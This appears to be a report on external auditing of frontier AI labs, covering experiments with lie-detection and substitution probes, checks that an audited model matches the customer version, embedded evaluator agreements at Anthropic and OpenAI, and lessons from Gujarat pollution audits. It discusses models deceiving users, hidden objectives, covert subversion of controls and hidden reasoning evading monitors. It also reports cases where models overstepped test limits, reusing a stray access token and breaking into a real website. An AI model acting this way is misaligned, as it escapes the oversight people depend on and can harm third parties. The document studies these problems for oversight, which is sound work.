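The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. They rewarded some for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gap between groups varied widely across the classifiers.

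The second task was to catch a developer who substitutes responses. The auditor asks about one input, such as a loan application, and the developer secretly returns the model's response to another. For each of 1,500 classifiers, the researchers chose a substitute input for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

The third task tested whether the probe could detect when a language model was lying. It used existing transcripts from four models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. The model had a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not this instruction.

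AUROC measures success on the second and third tasks. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Effect of more queries | Effect of more access | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (fall in average error) | 0.04 to 0.10, for all but the smaller probes | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
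| Substituted responses (rise in AUROC) | Helps up to about 100 queries | About 0.19, from 0.50 to 0.69 | Rarely helps |
| Lies (rise in AUROC) | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | 0.13 from the first hidden layer the probe sees | At most 0.035 |

Access added little to the fairness estimates because a fairness gap is a difference in outputs, which any user can see. The auditor's main problem is random error, which more queries reduce. Suppose an auditor compares the share of yes answers in the two groups, and it is about half in both. By the formula from the FrontierMath holdout example, the standard error of the gap is 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group and 1 point with 5,000. An auditor with a cheap, unrestricted API could therefore estimate the gap well without seeing inside the model.

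A substituted response is much harder to catch from outside. A probe given only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. A "no" looks the same whichever application produced it, so the probe would need prior information about how that particular model answers. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose.

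The result also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a side experiment, the researchers chose as a substitute the most similar input with the opposite prediction, without matching the model's confidence. The model was unsure about these substitutes, and the raw score alone was enough to detect nearly all of them. Modest access may therefore be enough to catch a careless developer, but not one who plans for the audit.

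In lie detection, nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. A possible compromise might therefore be for a lab to share that layer's activations and keep the rest of the model private.

### When more queries can replace access

An auditor can make up for missing access with more queries if the outputs contain the information the auditor needs but each one is noisy. No number of queries is enough if the outputs lack that information, as in the substitution task.

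Lie detection falls between these cases, and how far extra labelled replies can make up for not seeing hidden layers depends on the model. The table compares two auditors, both using the largest probes. One has 3,000 labelled replies and summary statistics of the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, but sees no hidden layers. The other has 100 labelled replies and sees one hidden layer.

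| Model | AUROC with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers | AUROC with 100 replies and one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |

Thirty times as much data more than made up for the missing layer with Mistral but fell far short with Qwen. A rule that set one level of access for every lab, based on tests of a single model, could therefore require too much from some labs and too little from others. The best results came from combining 3,000 replies with one hidden layer, which gave an average AUROC of 0.98.

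The probes scored this high only on the kind of lie in their training data. The researchers also tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question about weapons, and the average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the model deliberately picked a wrong multiple-choice answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra training data made the hidden-layer probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie on average, plausibly because they had learned details specific to the old ones. An auditor who looks inside a model for a form of deception that nobody has labelled could easily miss it.

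Other limits make it risky to apply the figures to a frontier audit. Each small classifier had five inputs and 865 parameters, while the largest language model in the study had 72 billion. The probes learned the fairness task from 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps the researchers knew, and no auditor has a thousand frontier models with known flaws to train probes on. Goyal and colleagues also note that a better method might achieve more with the same access, so their results are a lower bound on what an auditor could do.

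"Computing power" here meant the size of the probe. It did not include the computation needed to run the model through long tasks, where a larger compute budget can make a big difference, as it did in the UK AISI's hacking exercises. The general pattern is more likely than the exact numbers to hold in other cases, because it follows from what can be learned from the outputs.

### Is it the right model?

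All these results assume that the auditor is testing the model it thinks it is testing. Over an API, the auditor sees only a model name and the text returned, and the same name can refer to different models, as it did with the preview and public versions of o3. An auditor should not have to rely on the lab to volunteer that the model has changed.

Which version of the model an auditor should test depends on the claim being checked. An auditor checking the hacking claim made by Larkfield, the invented lab, needs the version without refusals. If the claim is that Larkfield's safeguards stop attackers, the auditor needs the version that customers use, with the same filters and instructions.

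An auditor can check the second kind of claim by comparing outputs:

1. The auditor opens ordinary customer accounts without telling Larkfield.
2. It sends the same 1,000 prompts through those accounts and through the connection that Larkfield set up for the audit.
3. It measures something about the answers, such as how many are refusals. Comparing the exact words would not work, because a model usually gives a different answer each time.
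4. A program randomly swaps the "audit" and "customer" labels within each pair of answers and recalculates the difference, thousands of times.
5. If random swaps almost never produce a difference as large as the real one, the two connections probably behave differently.

Suppose the model refuses 8 per cent of the prompts on the audit connection and 5 per cent on the customer accounts. With 1,000 prompts on each, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.1 percentage points, so a 3-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With 200 prompts on each, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the same gap could easily be chance.

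A significant difference means the audit results may not describe what customers get, and Larkfield should have to explain it. It does not show that Larkfield cheated, since a filter, a hidden instruction or a compressed copy of the model could each cause such a difference.

If the auditor finds no difference, it has learned less than it might seem. Suppose the two versions behave differently on a fraction q of all prompts, and the auditor would notice every such case it met. The chance that n random prompts include none of them is

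(1 − q)^n.

With 1,000 prompts and q at 0.3 per cent, the chance of a clean result is about 5 per cent. A clean result is therefore good evidence against differences on more than about 3 prompts in 1,000. But if customers send 100 million prompts a day, a difference that rare would affect 300,000 prompts daily. An auditor who chooses prompts on dangerous topics can detect rarer differences on those topics, but will learn less about everything else.

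Comparing answers from the auditor's access with answers from customer accounts cannot prove that both use the same weights. The comparison fails if the lab recognises the auditor's customer accounts and sends them to the audited version too. It also can't be made before release, when there is no public version. An auditor can save the answers from a pre-release test and repeat the prompts on launch day, but by then customers already have the model.

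More access makes the check stronger. If the lab reveals word probabilities, the auditor can feed the same text to both versions and compare the probabilities directly, without random word choice obscuring a difference. The substitution experiment shows the risk of relying on a single such signal, because a developer who knows which signal the auditor checks can try to match it. Proving that particular weights produced a particular answer requires something like secure hardware.

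### Finding a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden flaw and ask others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in 2025 and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, but the team limited to API access did not.

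This is the most direct evidence that black-box access can be too little for a safety audit, but it is limited. One team's failure may partly reflect its skill, its luck or the time it had. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear from the comparison which mattered more. This matters in practice because a lab might agree to share one but not the other.

Later research gives less reason to expect that access to a model's internals is enough by itself. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones. Goyal and colleagues' own probes had a clear advantage when they read one hidden layer, but lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar lies. Neither study gave the auditor the training data, which could also help because an auditor who reads what a lab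 rewarded may get an idea of what to look for before testing.

### Why labs limit access

Labs have real security reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues wrote their analysis for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff from frontier labs. They identify seven risks of giving outsiders access:

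- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- compromised login credentials
- access that persists when it should have ended

An evaluator with a copy of the weights is another target for hackers, including those who work for governments. A small non-profit may find it hard to match a large company's security. Activations, training data and internal documents could also reveal trade secrets to a competitor, and logs may contain customers' private conversations.

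Google funded the RUSI project and is one of the companies that would have to open its models to outsiders. The report says its views are not necessarily Google's, and it calls outside evaluation essential. It also acknowledges that labs restrict access over security fears while evaluators lack the information they need. Its list covers what could go wrong when a lab grants access, but a full list would also include the dangers that an auditor misses when a lab refuses.

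Even the lowest level of access carries risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary APIs to extract training data, copy a model's abilities into another model and bypass safeguards. Labs accept those risks from millions of paying customers, so security is a weak reason to give an auditor less access than customers get.

Security justifies controlling how an auditor works more than it justifies refusing access. Hurel and colleagues recommend measures such as giving evaluators only the access a test requires, for a limited time. GovAI argues that evaluators who work inside a lab can have deeper access under stronger security controls. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's staff were already at OpenAI's offices, which reduced the risk of theft. That risk does not explain why they had only seven questions. Confidentiality might explain some of the redactions, but readers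 cannot judge which ones.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that people cannot fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the lab can see its work, and that current methods do not protect evaluators' privacy adequately. Deeper access to the model can reduce that privacy further. Testing through an API already exposes the auditor's questions, and working on the lab's own computers could reveal more, including which results the auditor chose to pursue.

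### From access to evidence

In September 2026, leaders of frontier labs committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, though each lab is still working out the terms. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks in response how to ensure that the results are useful. An auditor could spend months inside a lab and still have no evidence for or against the lab's safety claims.

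Labs seldom make claims precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because labs do not make structured, standard claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Labs publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. An auditor with more access could help determine this by examining the training itself.

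Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that labs state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. It adds that access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions. The proposal gives an auditor a clear task, but if the lab alone writes the claims, it also decides what gets checked, so the auditor should be able to add claims that the lab would prefer not to make.

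Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims that supports. For the lie detectors, an AUROC of 0.99 would show that a probe can recognise one kind of lie that researchers told the model to tell. It would not measure how often the model lies unprompted. An auditor could truthfully report that figure and white-box access, and a reader might still draw the unsupported conclusion that the model rarely lies.

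Suppose Larkfield gives an auditor six months of on-site access to its weights and logs, and claims that its model is "safe for internal use". No single test could show that this is false. If Larkfield instead claims that its monitoring system flags at least 95 per cent of the model's attempts to disable logging, the auditor can stage 200 realistic attempts and count how many the system flags. If it flags 180, the detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 85 to 93 per cent, and the claim is false for attempts of that kind. The auditor needs access to the monitoring system to run this test, and a number from Larkfield to interpret the result.

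## The terms for evaluators who work inside the labs

An evaluator inside a lab can read training records, examine the monitoring systems and question the staff who built them. In return, the evaluator may have to use the lab's computers, ask permission to speak to employees and let the lab remove parts of the report before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their labs in the autumn of 2026, on different terms.

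### How embedding began

METR spent only 18 working days investigating the Hugging Face breach. Because it had agreed on its questions in advance and could not query the main model, it had little room to follow an unexpected lead and no way to test whether the model would do the same thing again.

Details of the breach alarmed the field, NPR reports, and both labs then promised outsiders much deeper access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators, as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The team would verify that the lab follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees.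 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Both companies also pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker, since a lab can partner with an evaluator without giving it anything like an employee's access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its later pilots as meeting the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

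### What the evaluators agreed to

Anthropic started first, and by 15 October a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

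On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

The table compares three of the arrangements. The details come mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The description of METR's equipment and workspace comes from 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). A dash marks missing information, so a rule may still exist.

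| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Number not given; OpenAI must approve each person |
| Duration | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and some staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
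| Devices and computing | Anthropic supplies hardware and a workspace | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | OpenAI supplies devices and a workspace, and pays for computing |
| Evaluator's own tools | — | — | Some |
| Payment | — | — | None |
| What the lab can redact | Any non-public information, in METR's November report | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
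| Disputes | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee |

Apollo's six people will have about 520 working days between them if they all work full time, nearly 30 times what METR had for the Hugging Face investigation. That should let them revise their questions as they learn more, if OpenAI agrees to the extra access.

METR's pilot with OpenAI differs in scope from its work at Anthropic. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. The pilot is close to an independent-method assessment, but it covers only one run.

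Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to fix problems in training, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is supplementation, extra help that should not count as an independent check. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire.

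### What "no veto" leaves out

A lab that cannot veto an evaluator's conclusions may still be able to redact the evidence for them. METR's November report assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because an account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a competitor do the same, which might also make AI development harder to control. But METR had come to assess how Anthropic speeds up its research, so the most relevant evidence was likely to be the most sensitive.

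METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but cannot judge whether METR weighed the missing evidence well. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it. Even so, these terms are better than the non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

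Redacting a single number can change how much readers can rely on a conclusion. Suppose the auditor of Larkfield's monitoring system reports a detection rate of 90 per cent, below the 95 per cent Larkfield claimed, and Larkfield redacts the number of attempts as confidential.

| Attempts staged | Attempts flagged | Detection rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 90% | About 85 to 93% |
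| 20 | 18 | 90% | About 70 to 97% |

A 90 per cent result from 200 attempts contradicts Larkfield's claim, but the same result from 20 attempts does not, because the true rate could easily be 95 per cent. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether it contradicts the claim. Evaluators could avoid this by agreeing in advance on facts that the lab may never redact, such as sample sizes and error rates.

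Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit may be hard to enforce, since evidence for a damaging finding will often include confidential information. Apollo can still explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

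### Transluce on OpenAI's computers

Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), so its assessment is mostly confirmatory. Transluce also has permission to use some of its own tools and evaluations, which could add an independent check. If Transluce's test found deception in a model that had passed OpenAI's test, the transcripts might show what OpenAI's test had missed. Transluce does not say which of its tools it may use or who chooses them.

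OpenAI will supply the on-site devices and infrastructure. This reduces the risk that model files or internal documents will leave the building, but the owner of a computer can usually see what people do on it. Nothing in the terms suggests that OpenAI plans to watch Transluce's staff. Still, Transluce would be wise to assume that OpenAI could see any private test it runs there, and to keep a separate holdout set that it never uses on OpenAI's equipment.

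OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing refusals should discourage unreasonable ones. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a lab could use them to keep out a troublesome critic, and Transluce makes no similar promise about staff whom OpenAI turns down.

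The most important restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about the models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Suppose a released model deceives users in 1 per cent of test conversations and the internal model does so in 5 per cent. Transluce could publish only the first figure. It would be accurate, but readers might wrongly take it as a guide to the models OpenAI's staff use.

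This restriction removes much of the public benefit of embedding, which Apollo and others have supported partly because severe risks can arise inside a lab long before release. However, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI's executives do not control as they do their own staff. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee and say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

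Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that gives Transluce broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it (confirms it as a company) or Apollo can establish it independently.

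Imagine that an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. There are three possible outcomes:

- OpenAI attests that this happened, and Apollo can publish it.
- OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds a week-long gap in the monitoring records and publishes that.
- OpenAI declines, and Apollo has no records that settle the matter. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's account.

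The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator should not present a casual remark as an established fact. But when the records are missing, or Apollo cannot see them, OpenAI decides whether the public hears the engineer's account. Readers can learn little from a refusal alone, because OpenAI might give the same reason for declining to confirm a true statement as a false one. The rule therefore does the least harm when the evaluator can see enough records to check most statements without OpenAI's help.

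NPR reports that Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. An employee with a concern about a manager may not want the company to know about the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. She said only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none has access to Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use.

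OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask. Access to internal messages would help more with finding out whom and what to ask, but it would also expose private conversations and unrelated business secrets. A lab could reduce that exposure by giving evaluators a search tool limited to channels about training, monitoring and incidents.

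OpenAI's staff also had a recent reason for caution. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, 2026). According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, says the stated problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

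### OpenAI's principles and Apollo's four claims

OpenAI had written guidance for outsiders before the pilots began, in its May 2026 playbook and the principles it published in September. Constantin reports that the September document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with stated conditions, assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

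OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in them, and whether training rewards deception or getting round restrictions. It also wants assessors with grey-box access to test whether its safeguards withstand attacks and prevent models from giving dangerous help in cybersecurity and biology. The document lets labs request redactions.

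Apollo's pilot puts this approach into practice. It will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly undermining its own or its successors' alignment or controls:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A single confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim, but no practical amount of searching could prove it. As with the comparison of audit and customer accounts, a clean random sample only limits how common the problem could be. Here the limit also depends on how many attempts Apollo would notice. If a fraction q of all records contain an attempt, and Apollo would notice a fraction s of those among the n records it reads, the chance of finding none is

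(1 − sq)^n.

Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives an approximate upper limit of q = 3/(sn). With 10,000 records and perfect detection, the limit is 3 attempts per 10,000. If Apollo would notice only half the attempts, the limit doubles to 6 per 10,000. Across a million records, up to 600 attempts would then be compatible with a clean result.

The third claim therefore depends heavily on the fourth. If models can hide their reasoning, s is small, and finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened. The calculation also requires a random sample. If OpenAI selected the records, a clean result would be weak evidence about the rest. Apollo should ask for a list of all relevant records and draw its own sample from it.

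Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. Each will state its methods and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. If the reports left those questions out, readers might assume Apollo had found nothing wrong.

### Security reasons for controlling the work

OpenAI's programme includes a secure on-site environment. A lab might want one because models can go beyond the intended limits of tests run by outside organisations. In August, OpenAI described two cases in which its own models had done so.

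One case involved the UK AISI, which had asked models to break into a simulated network. It gave them live internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure their full ability under realistic conditions. AISI identified 19 events in which models exceeded the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another lab's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and in the other it tried and failed to make a server containing attack code reachable from the internet.

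AISI detected the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. It found that its own instructions may have contributed, because they did not explicitly tell the models how they could use the internet.

The other incident was the misconfigured test at Irregular. An invented target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

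OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and its expectations for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests. These concerns are good reasons to control tests in which a model can act. They are much weaker reasons to stop an evaluator from reading internal messages or interviewing staff, because neither could give a model internet access. Working on a lab's premises doesn't guarantee containment either. Apollo Research points out that the Hugging Face breach arose during OpenAI's own development work.

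Tighter containment can also make a test less realistic. An evaluator who cannot give a model internet access may underestimate what it could do for an attacker who can. The lab and the evaluator could agree on a limited list of websites, record every connection, and state in the report what the model could not reach.

### Minimum conditions and the critics

More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) two months before OpenAI announced its pilots. Some signatories work for evaluators, including Transluce and METR, so they have a professional interest in better access, but they also have a reason not to demand terms that would keep them out.

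The letter has five conditions, which the agreements meet only in part:

| Condition | How the published terms compare |
|---|---|
| Independence, editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings | Transluce has editorial control and accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, who can share their disagreements | OpenAI has four evaluators; Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
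| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with contact with the board and limited redactions | Transluce can contact a board committee, but both labs can seek to redact more than the letter allows |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce lists no such protection among its terms |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | METR comes close at Anthropic; Transluce says its own access does not compare |

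The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. METR's and Transluce's terms instead refer to "non-public information", which could cover almost anything inside a company.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The industry has no agreed standard, but OpenAI had the letter's conditions to work from, as well as AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard for outside evaluations. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Von Arx's complaint that the scope is too narrow could still be right, because an evaluator with deep access to a few tools and models can miss a problem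 elsewhere.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, and he considers the partners credible. But he says the pilots fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The terms support both points. Apollo's and METR's work could reveal problems that pre-release testing would miss, but an employee doing the same job would not normally need permission to talk to most colleagues.

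Gyges makes a more basic objection to METR's role at Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges was writing in September, before the six-person team started, but the point about authority still applies. Unlike a government regulator, which can compel a bank to change its behaviour, METR can criticise Anthropic but cannot order it to pause training or fix a monitoring system.

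Publication can still put pressure on a lab. According to NPR, METR's November report raised concern about how close leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful models without human help, and some people in the field called for new regulation. The report had this effect even without most of its strongest evidence. But this pressure works through public opinion and lawmakers, which may be too slow if an evaluator finds that a lab is already using a dangerous model internally.

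The access limits could also prevent Apollo's pilot from reaching a definitive finding, researchers at Nightingale said, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo's right to explain those limits would then be especially valuable. If Apollo cannot establish whether models attempted subversion during internal use, OpenAI should not cite the pilot as evidence that they did not.

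## Who funds, hires and owns the evaluators

Even without a redaction clause, a lab can influence an evaluator by deciding whom to invite back, supplying free computing, buying other services from the evaluator, offering its staff jobs or investing in it. There is little direct evidence of how much these ties change findings about AI models. The best evidence on auditors in general comes from audits of polluting factories in western India.

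### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed inaccurate reports.

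Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

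Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. About half the plants carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
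3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

For each pollutant, the researchers measured an auditor's error as

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings,

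and then averaged the errors across water and air pollutants. An auditor who matched the repeat readings exactly would score zero.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors' reports on these plants falsely put pollution within the legal limit 29 per cent of the time, often just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, according to a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut pollution the most.

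Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. The improvement held up when the researchers compared each firm's reports for assigned plants with its reports for plants that had hired it. The same firms reported more honestly when the plant could no longer choose or pay them, so better auditors do not explain the result.

Higher pay alone does not explain the improvement either, because honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than skipping the measurements, while average pay rose by only 21,000. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed, although they found weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor who expects re-checks still gains business from a reputation for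 leniency.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI labs

A lab can usually decide which evaluator to let in, as the plants in Gujarat could. This can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators use different methods, and their scores for a model from Larkfield, the invented lab, would average 53 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. Larkfield's policy requires stronger safeguards at 50 per cent. If Larkfield knows from earlier models which evaluator's methods give the lowest scores and hires that evaluator, the expected score is about 47 per cent, compared with 53 per cent under random assignment.

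Some AI evaluators depend less on money from the companies they evaluate than pollution auditors in Gujarat did. METR takes no payment from labs, and Transluce is doing its OpenAI pilot unpaid. But both need access to the next model, as the auditors needed the next contract, and a lab can refuse access without giving a reason.

Gujarat's remedies are harder to apply to AI audits because few organisations can test models for scheming or biological misuse, whereas Gujarat had dozens of firms that could all take the same readings. The state also had a regulator that could close a plant for failing to submit an audit.

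AI evaluations are also harder to re-check. The colleges and the auditors used the same technology and standard procedures, so a large difference between their readings pointed to a false report. If two AI evaluators get different scores with different harnesses, nobody can tell whether one was lenient or had a weak harness. A fair re-check would need the original evaluator's tools, which may be private.

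Random checks also deter less when there are few audits. If each false report has a 20 per cent chance of a re-check, the chance that k false reports all escape is

(1 − 0.2)^k = 0.8^k.

This figure is 11 per cent for an auditor who files ten false reports and 80 per cent for one who files a single false report about a frontier model. A scheme for AI labs would have to re-check most audits, or repeat a random sample of tasks within every audit.

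### Credit ratings and hiring software

In one respect, credit-rating agencies are more like AI evaluators than pollution auditors are, because they make judgments rather than take readings. The company that issues a bond often pays for its rating. In a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues summarise, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

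This is a correlation, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ in other ways. But the design works without knowing a company's true risk, which suits AI, where nobody knows a model's true risk. Researchers could have two evaluators assess the same models and see whether the gap between their results grows when one has more to lose. The evaluators would need to use the same harness and test set on at least some of the models, so that differences in their tools did not look like bias.

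New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires a yearly independent audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must publish the results, which include an impact ratio for each group by race and sex. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common warning threshold in discrimination cases.

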